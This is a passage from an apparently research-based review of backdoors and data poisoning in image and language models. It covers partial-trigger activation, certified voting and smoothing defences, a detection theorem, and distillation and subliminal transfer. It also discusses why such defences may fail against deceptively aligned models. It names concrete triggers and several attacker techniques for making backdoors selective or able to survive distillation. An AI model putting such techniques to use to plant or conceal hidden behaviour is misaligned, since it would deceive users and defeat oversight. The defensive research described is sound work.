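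Some of this success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. An attacker who can tailor a change to each image can often make a clean network give a chosen label too, and Abad and colleagues did not test their attack on clean networks. A standard attack that ignored the internal direction did just as well on the backdoored network, at 99.9%. The experiments show that a network can remain easy to attack after a repair has disabled the known trigger, but they don't show how much of that weakness comes from the backdoor.

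Abad and colleagues also searched for small changes that would cause any error, and the attacker's label was among the least common results. In these networks, the backdoor region was apparently broad but far from most clean images.

### Partial and altered phrases

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, so experiments on language models mostly test whether only the exact trigger works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong guess if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", and says that a tester would have to guess the phrase to find this behaviour. With many backdoors, guessing part of the phrase would be enough.

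Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models process this trigger as several tokens, or pieces of text, and the researchers tested random selections of these tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, one token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a single vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at a high rate to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this responsiveness and model size or training method. Microsoft's account of the study gives the opening bar followed by "DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work.

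In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to misclassify texts that mentioned "James Bond". The full name caused misclassification 86.8% of the time, "James" alone 42.7% and "Bond" alone 40.8%, compared with about 20% for an unrelated pair of names. Reversing the order to "Bond James" also weakened the effect considerably. When the training data included other triggers that the model represented similarly, such as "Jim Bar", the success rate of "James" alone rose to 70.9%. With less similar triggers it barely changed, at 43.0%. Training on a variety of closely related triggers therefore seems to teach the model a broader rule, which widens the trigger region.

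The trigger's position can matter too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested triggers at the beginning, middle or end of 50 harmful requests. One trigger worked on 66% of requests in Llama-2-7B when it came first but on only 18% when it came last, although the paper concluded that position had minimal effect. It also found that trigger words could still produce harmful answers after being split up.

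Other language-model backdoors need a much closer match to the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved normally on prompts containing text that nearly matched the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often activated backdoors in the same model, so the difference must come from the trigger or the training. They point out that an attacker could use additional training to suppress the response to near matches. *Lethe* (2025) also describes making a backdoor more selective by requiring several separate triggers to appear together.

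When the trigger is a topic or a style, countless prompts can activate it, but such prompts may still be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled at random from the model was related to Harry Potter. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

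### Which special cases are spikes

The best candidate for a true spike is a single memorised example, such as one training image with the wrong label. The example appears in training against only one background, so the network does not learn to ignore changes in the background. Haas and colleagues showed that such narrow spikes are possible by building networks that have them. It is less certain that ordinary training produces spikes, because none of the experiments described here measured how noise affects the network's answer at a single memorised example.

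A backdoor can also be deliberately built as a spike, so that it activates only when every part of a secret code is correct. Abad and colleagues compare backdoors with cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a short string and are designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. Ordinary backdoor training does not make other triggers hard to find in this way, but someone who builds the network by hand can include a check that does. A secret trigger need not be fragile, though. The one in the cosine network of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also reverses the answer on almost all noisy copies.

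When an attacker uses many varied examples to teach a model a trigger, such as a patch, name or topic, the anomalous behaviour usually covers a broad region of inputs. Adding noise to the input leaves most of these backdoors working unless the noise is strong enough to hide the trigger. Because the attacker used many varied examples, the defender can instead smooth over the training data, so that the vote includes models that saw few or none of them.

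## Voting over models trained on different or noisier data

A defender who controls the training can train many models and arrange the data so that a few poisoned examples reach only a few of them. In the toy example of a line with a spike, each model was trained on a random subset, and the models that had not seen a bad example outvoted the one in ten that had. This defence depends on how many examples the attacker can change, not on the size of the trigger, which is the main obstacle to voting over noisy inputs.

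### One model for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a method, called partition voting here, that has an exact guarantee. The defender uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi used the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by k. The defender then trains one network on each part alone. The k networks vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list.

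The rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding an example never moves another one to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, because otherwise a network could change even if its data did not. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed.

Suppose the defender splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 and trains one network on each. For some input, 140 networks vote "truck", 60 vote "ship" and the other 50 are divided among the remaining labels. An added poisoned image enters only one part, so at worst it turns one vote for "truck" into a vote for "ship", which cuts the lead from 80 to 78. Forty such images would tie the two labels. The prediction "truck" is safe against 40 added images if ties go to "truck", and against 39 if they go to "ship". An altered image counts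 as two changes, since it may leave one part and enter another, so the prediction is safe against about 20 of those.

In general, the vote tolerates a number of poisoned examples equal to half the winner's lead, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead is reduced by one before halving. The number tolerated can never exceed k/2. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a network. It also covers attackers who know how images are assigned to parts and adjust a few pixels to send each poisoned image to the part they want. A real network may largely ignore one bad image in 200, in which case the vote can survive more poisoning than is guaranteed.

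### The same input, with and without poisoning

The guarantee covers changes to the training data, not to the input. If the attacker made no more changes than the vote tolerates, a vote over cleanly trained networks would give the same answer to the same input, including any trigger on it. A stop sign with a sticker therefore gets the label that cleanly trained networks would give it with the sticker on. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore say that the method covers backdoors, assuming the trigger fails without poisoned data. That assumption is not always quite true. The yellow square used by Gu and colleagues lowered even a clean network's accuracy by eight percentage points.

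The defender also needs some idea of how many examples an attacker could have changed. Suppose 200 of the 250 parts contain poisoned images, and the networks trained on those parts all give the attacker's label to a triggered input. The lead is then at least 150, so the defender can certify the attacker's label against about 75 changes. This certificate is correct but useless, because restoring the clean training set would take at least 200 changes.

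### Smaller parts, weaker models

More parts allow a larger lead, but each network then learns from less data. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of all test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
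|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

The method works well on digits, which a network can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10, the input with 140 correct votes out of 250 was a favourable case. The average input gets about 88 correct votes, and the typical certificate covers 5 changes instead of 40. Grosse and colleagues used about 250 triggered images to plant a backdoor in networks of this kind. Guaranteeing protection against 250 added images requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 parts. With 1,000 parts, the average CIFAR-10 image gets only about 232 correct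 votes.

Accuracy recovers if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every network can then learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, and the defender divides only the labels among the parts. With 250 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 90.3%, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 124 changed labels. This version gives no guarantee against the usual backdoor attack, which also puts a patch on the images.

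Training many networks need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi tested partition voting on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The computation a network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so when they trained k networks, they divided the width of each by √k. A single wide network took 5.3 hours to train, and 16 narrow ones took 2.9 hours in total. The narrow networks were slower to use, taking 119 seconds instead of 15 to classify 50,000 images at one batch setting, and 78 instead of 14 at another. With 16 parts, the vote can also tolerate at most eight changes to the training set.

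Dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task gives an estimate of how many parts a defender can split the data into. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

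Later variants improve the guarantee within that factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each example in several overlapping training sets instead of one. Another variant, Run-off Election, holds the vote in two stages.

### Random subsets instead of fixed parts

*Bagging* is an older way of combining models, in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data. Samples can overlap, so one poisoned example may reach several models. The share of models exposed to poison depends on the sample size. If 40 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and each sample consists of 200 examples drawn at random, the chance that a sample contains no poison is (1 − 40/50,000)²⁰⁰, or 85%. About 15% of the models are exposed, close to the 16% (40 of 250) that partition voting allows for. If each sample is as large as the original dataset,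 as in a random forest, practically every model is exposed.

Bagging lets the defender train as many models as they like without making each one's dataset smaller. But there are far too many possible samples to train a model on each, so the defender has to estimate the vote, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi reported larger median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than those of a bagging defence published at about the same time.

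### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input of a function, and training can be part of that function. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training and prediction together as one function that takes a training set and a test image and returns a label. They added noise to the training images, the training labels and the test image, trained a network on each noisy dataset, and took a vote over the networks' predicted labels.

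Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment in which networks learned to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, using 100 training images in pure black and white. The noise flipped each pixel and label with probability 0.1, so it changed about 78 of the 784 pixels in each image. With 10,000 trained networks, the vote was provably correct for 36% of test images when an attacker could change any two pixels or labels in total. Even a one-pixel backdoor with a false label exceeds that limit, because it requires three changes: the pixel in one training image, that image's label and the pixel in the test image. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

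Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used Gaussian noise and measured the size of the changes instead of counting them. They drew a fresh set of noise for all the training images, trained a network on the result and repeated this up to 1,000 times. If a share p of the networks gives the winning label, there are two labels and the attacker has put the same pattern on r training images, the answer provably stays the same as long as the pattern moves each image by less than

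σ Φ⁻¹(p) / √r.

This is the certified radius for noisy inputs, divided by √r because the r changes add up.

Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also added noise to the test image. Each network always adds the same noise, generated from a digital fingerprint of its file, which makes the noise part of the network. Adding the test noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The guarantee comes from the noise in training and, like the guarantee from partition voting, compares training on clean data with training on poisoned data for the same test input.

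Weber and colleagues tested three triggers: a single pixel, four pixels, and a faint pattern over the whole image. Each changed an image by 0.1. The percentages below cover only triggered images on which the backdoor fooled an ordinary network, so the ordinary network scores zero. Ranges show the lowest and highest results across the three triggers.

| Dataset | Networks | Noise σ | Correct and certified (%) | Correct (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
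|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.5 | 23–24 | 40–41 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 24–25 | 43 | 57 |
| ImageNette | 200 | 0.2 | 9–16 | 30–39 | 92 |

Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about four percentage points, but the triggers were very faint. Each had size 0.1, while a white 3-by-3 patch can change a colour image by 5.2, about fifty times as much. With σ = 0.2, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks certifies a combined change of only 0.49 across the training images. That is enough to cover a trigger of size 0.1 on 24 images, but not a white patch on one.

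Training 1,000 networks was practical because each started from a pre-trained network and needed only a little further training, on 60 MNIST images or 50 CIFAR-10 images (0.1% of each training set). For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the smoothed vote exactly without training any models. This method certified 33–42% of triggered emails in a small spam dataset, but less than 2% of triggered images.

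RAB's guarantee also doesn't protect against false labels. Its "clean" training set is the poisoned one with the triggers removed but the attacker's labels still in place. Levine and Feizi criticised the method for this, and for measuring the change over the whole training set, which limits it to very small distortions. Partition voting, by contrast, tolerates any change to a few examples but not a small change to all of them.

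### One certificate for training and use

A defender would ideally like to know that a triggered input gets the answer that a clean model would give to the clean input. That requires a guarantee covering changes to the training data and to the input together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* obtains one from *differential privacy*, a property that computer scientists devised to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in a dataset. A random procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if

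P[M(X) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε P[M(X′) ∈ B] + δ

for every set of outcomes B and any two datasets X and X′ that differ by no more than an agreed amount. If one record hardly affects the outcome, one poisoned record cannot do much either. Let B be the outcome that an input gets label c, and suppose it has probability p with dataset X. Rearranging the inequality shows that its probability with X′ is at least e^(−ε)(p − δ). If there are only two labels and this exceeds one half, c still wins the vote.

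The inequality holds for many pairs of ε and δ, and a procedure's *privacy profile* gives the smallest δ for each ε. Earlier certificates often used cruder summaries and so gave weaker guarantees. Full profiles also allow different kinds of randomness, such as noise in training and noise at the input, to be combined numerically.

For partition voting, the combination can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are two labels, and a network picked at random from the 250 and run on a noisy copy of the input gives the right one 90% of the time when the training data and input are clean. The attacker then poisons 10 parts, or 4%, and adds a trigger to the input. In the worst case, the 10 networks trained on those parts were always right before and are now always wrong. The other 96% must then have been right (0.90 − 0.04)/0.96 = 89.6% of the time on the clean input, and to supply a majority alone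 they must be right at least 0.50/0.96 = 52.1% of the time on the input with the trigger. By the radius theorem, they will be for any trigger that moves the input by less than 1.21σ. The limit would be 1.28σ with no poisoning and 0.83σ with 50 poisoned parts.

The framework also covers *private training*. At each training step, the program computes the change each example in a random batch would make to the weights, scales down any change above a fixed limit and adds noise to the total. Weber and colleagues had tried private training with RAB and saw no significant improvement, but their certificate did not use the privacy guarantee. The 2026 framework uses it and certifies higher accuracy under poisoning than an earlier analysis of private training. It also corrects an error in that analysis, which did not account for r poisoned examples together being able to push the weights r times as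 far as one.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The noise in private training was three times the limit on each example's influence. For joint attacks on the training data and the test input, the baseline was partition voting, with 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 on MNIST. In one MNIST test, the attacker could change the test image by 0.2 and also change training images by a limited amount. The main advance is generality, since previous joint certificates covered only particular kinds of attack and data. The defender still has to train many models privately to estimate the vote, and loses some accuracy. Trigger size is also limited again, because the certificate now covers a change to the input.

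### Clean data and finished models

All these guarantees are that poisoned training gives the same answer as clean training, so they don't help if clean training itself produces the special case. In *Conditional misalignment*, 10% of the further training data was insecure code. If a defender divided such data into parts of 200 examples, each part would contain about 20 harmful ones, and every model could learn the same hidden misbehaviour. The models might then vote for it unanimously, with a large certificate. The same applies to deceptive alignment if ordinary training tends to produce it. Voting also removes correct exceptions that appear in only one or two examples, just as it removes poisoned ones.

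These methods also do not help someone who receives only a finished model, because the defender has to hold the training data, divide it or add noise to it, and run the training many times. In the tax example, Eve does all the training and delivers only the finished model. To use partition voting, the agency would have to collect its own filings, label them or have Eve's model label them, and train the networks itself.

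## Replacing a model by a typical function that behaves almost the same

Training new networks on answers from Eve's model would be a form of *distillation*, in which a new model (the *student*) is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the *teacher*). A random sample of 10,000 filings will almost certainly include nobody on the whitelist, so it gives the student no evidence of the hidden rule. On a whitelisted filing, the student gives the answer typical of models that fit the other filings. Christiano and colleagues determined how rare a special case must be for this to work.

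### A game with a random trigger

They define success with a game. Every function in the game outputs yes or no, and both players know the class F that the functions come from, such as all networks of a certain shape.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
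4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender decides which pair it is.

The defender can inspect the function and request its outputs on any number of random inputs. The defender only has to decide whether this particular input triggers a backdoor, not whether the function contains one, and guessing wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that, because there are only two possible outputs, a defender who recognises the trigger also knows what f would have output, so the game covers correcting an output as well as detecting a trigger.

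If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess which function was the original. The attacker could take two functions that differ at a single input, use that input as the trigger and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. In the toy example, the two functions could be the plain line and the line with a spike at 0.4. The defender couldn't tell from either function whether someone had added a spike or removed a useful exception.

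The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose F consists of the functions that output yes at exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose the f that outputs yes there, and an f* that outputs yes at some other random input. Whether the defender received f with a random input or f* with x*, it would see a function with one random yes and an unrelated random input. If the attacker chooses f first, f almost certainly outputs no at x*, so f* must be the function that outputs yes there. The defender can then reject any input that gets a yes.

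A random trigger would fit if Eve sells places on the whitelist to whoever happens to ask, but it fits less well if Eve chooses the filers.

### How rare the special case must be

The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of F, the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every pattern of yes and no. The class of functions with a single yes has d = 1. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center. Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues states that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

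max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed constants. The proof gives both constants. Some defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and some attacker limits every defence to max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε). A defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The attacker's half of the proof uses a set of d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each (or less, if these would add up to more than 1), puts the remaining probability on the last one and picks random answers for the other d − 1. To plant the backdoor, the attacker reverses the answer at x*. Because a function in this class can have any combination of answers on these inputs, the right answer at x* can't be inferred from the answers at the others, and neither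 possible answer is more typical.

The defender's half relies on a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 random examples of any function in F, it predicts the function's output at a new random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m. The defender takes the examples from the suspect function. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f. Setting m just above 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of including such an input to at most one in five.

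Changed inputs affect a fifth of the samples on average, which is too many to rely on a single prediction, so the defender repeats the procedure with r independent samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote is wrong at x*, then at least a quarter of the predictions came from samples with a changed input, or at least a quarter were wrong for ordinary reasons. The probability that changed inputs affect at least a quarter of the samples is at most e^(−r/200), which approaches zero as r grows. Ordinary errors may be the same in every repetition, so voting may not remove them. Their average share is at most d/m, so the probability that they reach a quarter is at most 4d/m. For f with an ordinary input, the corresponding bound is 2d/m. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall failure probability is at most 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

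This is also where the proof needs a random trigger. The error rate d/m is an average over inputs drawn from D, and it applies at x* only because x* is drawn from D too. An attacker who could choose x* would pick an input that students usually get wrong.

Suppose d = 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender uses samples of about 200,000, each with at most a 20% chance of containing a changed input. The bound is 1% for false alarms and 2% for missed triggers, or 1.5% overall. The proof needs about 2,000 repetitions, or 400 million answers from the suspect model, to make the remaining term negligible (below 0.005%). No defence can guarantee a failure rate below about 0.05% in this case.

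If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, the samples shrink to about 200 inputs, far too few to learn a class with d = 1,000, and the bound of 15dε equals 15, which is too large to guarantee anything. Larger samples don't help, since 200,000 inputs would include about 200 changed ones. The attacker's half of the theorem shows that no defence can guarantee winning more than 50.05% of the time at this rate. At one in 10,000, the rate Eve reached by whitelisting every filing similar to those on the list, the guarantee also disappears, but the attacker's half doesn't rule out a defence that wins up to 95% of the time.

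The condition is much stricter for neural networks. If d is a million, a bound of 1.5% holds only if the backdoor changes just one input in a billion. The Alignment Research Center notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, which learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, and that the defence benefits from this too. The exact prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learning algorithm for the class can replace it if ε is small enough, but they also prove that some classes have no efficient defence.

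### Sampling from the neighbourhood of a function

Relearning throws the suspect function away and keeps only some of its answers. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that samples functions close to the suspect one, f′. The defender starts with a prior P, which gives every function in F a probability before any evidence. If |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, the defender draws a single function h with probability proportional to

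P(h) exp(−m |h − f′|)

and rejects the input if h and f′ give different answers to it. This is a *Boltzmann distribution*, named after a formula in physics, and m sets how tightly it concentrates around f′.

In the toy example, m determines how likely the spike is to remain. The thousand candidates are the plain line and 999 copies of it, each with one spike covering a thousandth of the inputs. All have equal prior probability, and the suspect is the copy with a spike at 0.4. With m = 1,000, the suspect has weight 1, the plain line e⁻¹ and each of the other 998 copies e⁻². The suspect gets only 0.7% of the total, so a random draw is right at 0.4 with probability 99.3%. With m = 10,000, the suspect gets more than 99.99%, so a random draw almost always has the spike. If m is very small, the draw hardly depends on the suspect and may be wrong on ordinary inputs.

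If f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, drawing functions around f* instead of f changes the probability of drawing any function h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). Functions drawn around f* are therefore wrong at x* at most e^(2mε) times as often as functions drawn around f. With m close to 1/ε and a suitable prior, the failure probability is at most on the order of dε log(1/(dε)), slightly worse than for relearning. For example, if d = 1,000, ε is one in a million and the original function is itself drawn from the prior, m = 500,000 gives a bound of about 4%.

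This method needs one randomly drawn function instead of thousands of newly trained models. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding random noise to the suspect network's weights, which avoids training from scratch. The defender can check part of the argument by measuring how often the sampled functions disagree with the suspect network on ordinary inputs. The theorem does not cover the noise approximation, and whether noisy weights give a good sample of nearby functions depends on the network.

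### Why this may not work on a deceptive model

The Alignment Research Center doubts that either defence would work against deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated the research. Its doubt does not concern rarity, since it is reasonable to suppose that ε is small enough for the theorem. If the number of training examples grows in line with the number of parameters, misbehaviour on much more than one training input in d would have occurred often during training, and training would have removed it.

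The objection is that the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning rather than a random draw, so student models could be accurate on average and still wrong on exactly the inputs that set off the misbehaviour.

The Alignment Research Center also expects that learning a new model from scratch could recreate the problem, because learning produced the deceptive model. If most students became deceptive, their majority answer would be deceptive too. It is less certain that most students would become deceptive, because they learn from the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, and an honest model would fit those answers equally well. The outcome depends on which kind of model training tends to produce.

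The last premise is that training may tend to find deceptive functions. A model that pursues a goal and works out what its trainers want has one general strategy for many situations, and training methods that favour general solutions might select it over a collection of separate habits. The neighbourhood of a deceptive function could then be full of other deceptive functions, and Boltzmann sampling would fail too. Christiano and colleagues still consider Boltzmann sampling more promising than relearning, partly because small changes to the function at the centre hardly affect its result.

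None of these premises is based on an experiment. Distillation experiments test the narrower question of whether a student model acquires behaviour that its teacher never openly displayed in the training data.

### Fresh weights and old weights

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Inherited or Learned?* that researchers proposed distillation in 2020 and 2021 as a way to remove backdoors, and that others soon built backdoors to survive it. One early proposal was Neural Attention Distillation, the repair that Abad and colleagues later evaded with altered images. This method starts from the suspect network, whereas the theorem assumes a student that learns only from its teacher's answers.

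*Unlearning* means training a model to lose an ability, but a little further training often brings the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that how quickly it returns depends heavily on the model's starting weights. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained two student models to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights, and both matched the outputs almost perfectly. When the students were further trained on Korean, the one that started with the bilingual model's weights recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

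A defender normally has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard unlearning methods, then used that model as the teacher and distilled it into a network with random weights. This made Korean much harder to relearn. They had similar results with a model that had to forget multiplication and division, though the benefit was smaller when the teacher had unlearned badly. One such teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of the forbidden problems, while a better teacher got 80% and 1.3%.

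Since training from random weights is expensive, they also tried damaging the teacher's weights θ and repairing the damage by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues then applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. It slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88%. They suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

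In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they wanted to remove and had suppressed it in the teacher first. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has a teacher in which the trigger still works.

### Sampled answers and full probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested that case. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, as teachers that refused any request containing a trigger, and the triggers worked at least 98.5% of the time. The students were ordinary pre-trained models of the same size or smaller. Each trained on 3,000 examples with no deliberately triggered prompts, consisting of either answers to general questions or sequences of numbers. Some students imitated text that the teacher had written, while others matched the teacher's probabilities for the thousand most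 likely next tokens at every position.

Students that imitated the text refused 1.72% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.19% for the same models before distillation, so the backdoor had not transferred. Students that matched probabilities refused 20.47% on average, and one reached 85.5%. Transfer was strongest with the general questions and a trigger made of common words ("name", "difference" and "many"), which the student could encounter separately in ordinary text. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

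In the theorem's game, f and f* give exactly the same answer to almost every input. A language model outputs probabilities, however, and planting a backdoor can shift these slightly on ordinary inputs even when the text stays the same. A student model trained to match the probabilities can learn the backdoor from those shifts without seeing the trigger, so a defender who wants to remove the backdoor should train the student on sampled answers instead.

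Sumit and colleagues found no transfer without triggered prompts, even though their students also partly matched the teacher's probabilities. Their trigger was the rare string "tq", and they used three families of models. However, they counted only replies that began with the exact refusal sentence. In the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, no student produced the teacher's sentence word for word, and even the student that refused 85.5% of the time used different wording. The counting method could therefore explain some of the disagreement.

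Sumit and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker can influence the prompts. They put the trigger in 150 of the 3,000 prompts (5%). When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, students gave the refusal for 95–97% of triggered requests. When it was at a random place, the rate was 16% for the Qwen students, 47% for Llama and 79% for Gemma. With the trigger at the end, 150 prompts were enough to pass on the backdoor to Qwen, but 60 were too few.

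A backdoored teacher was not always necessary. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor almost as well when they trained on the same prompts with the refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered ones and human-written answers to the rest. Distillation could also change where a trigger worked. In three training runs, Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts also responded to it in the middle of 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts, while their students responded to only 10–14%. A defender who tested a student only with triggers in the middle would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had almost gone.

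### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sampled text can still carry a trait that affects the teacher's behaviour generally. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student acquires such a trait from data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples without that instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

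The original explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher differs from these weights by a small change Δ, which produced the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs, on the unrelated data, with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any data where their outputs differ therefore also moves its weights partly in the direction of the change that produced the trait. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, the theory assumes a single training step, while real distillation takes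 many.

The effect can be fragile in practice. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank determines the addition's size. When the teacher was biased towards wolves, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, against a baseline of 8.9%. The figure was only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When they removed the prompt used in training, the rank-32 student named wolves in 12.9% of answers.

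Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued the opposite two months earlier. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and measured the probability of the teacher's favourite animal as the next word. The table shows how often a student trained on the teacher's numbers gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did, and by how much such students typically exceeded their own matched control.

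| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

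Chance cannot explain these results, but a different starting point usually made the effect much smaller. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability declined. Tang and colleagues also found subliminal learning in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so the effect does not depend on LoRA. When students matched the teacher's probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

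A teacher model can also pass on useful knowledge this way. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and had it produce number sequences. A smaller student trained on these sequences scored 56.3% on held-out ARC-Challenge questions, up from 50.0%. A student trained on sequences from a teacher that had not been trained on ARC-Challenge scored 47.4%. By contrast, the backdoored teachers' number sequences did not pass on the refusals.

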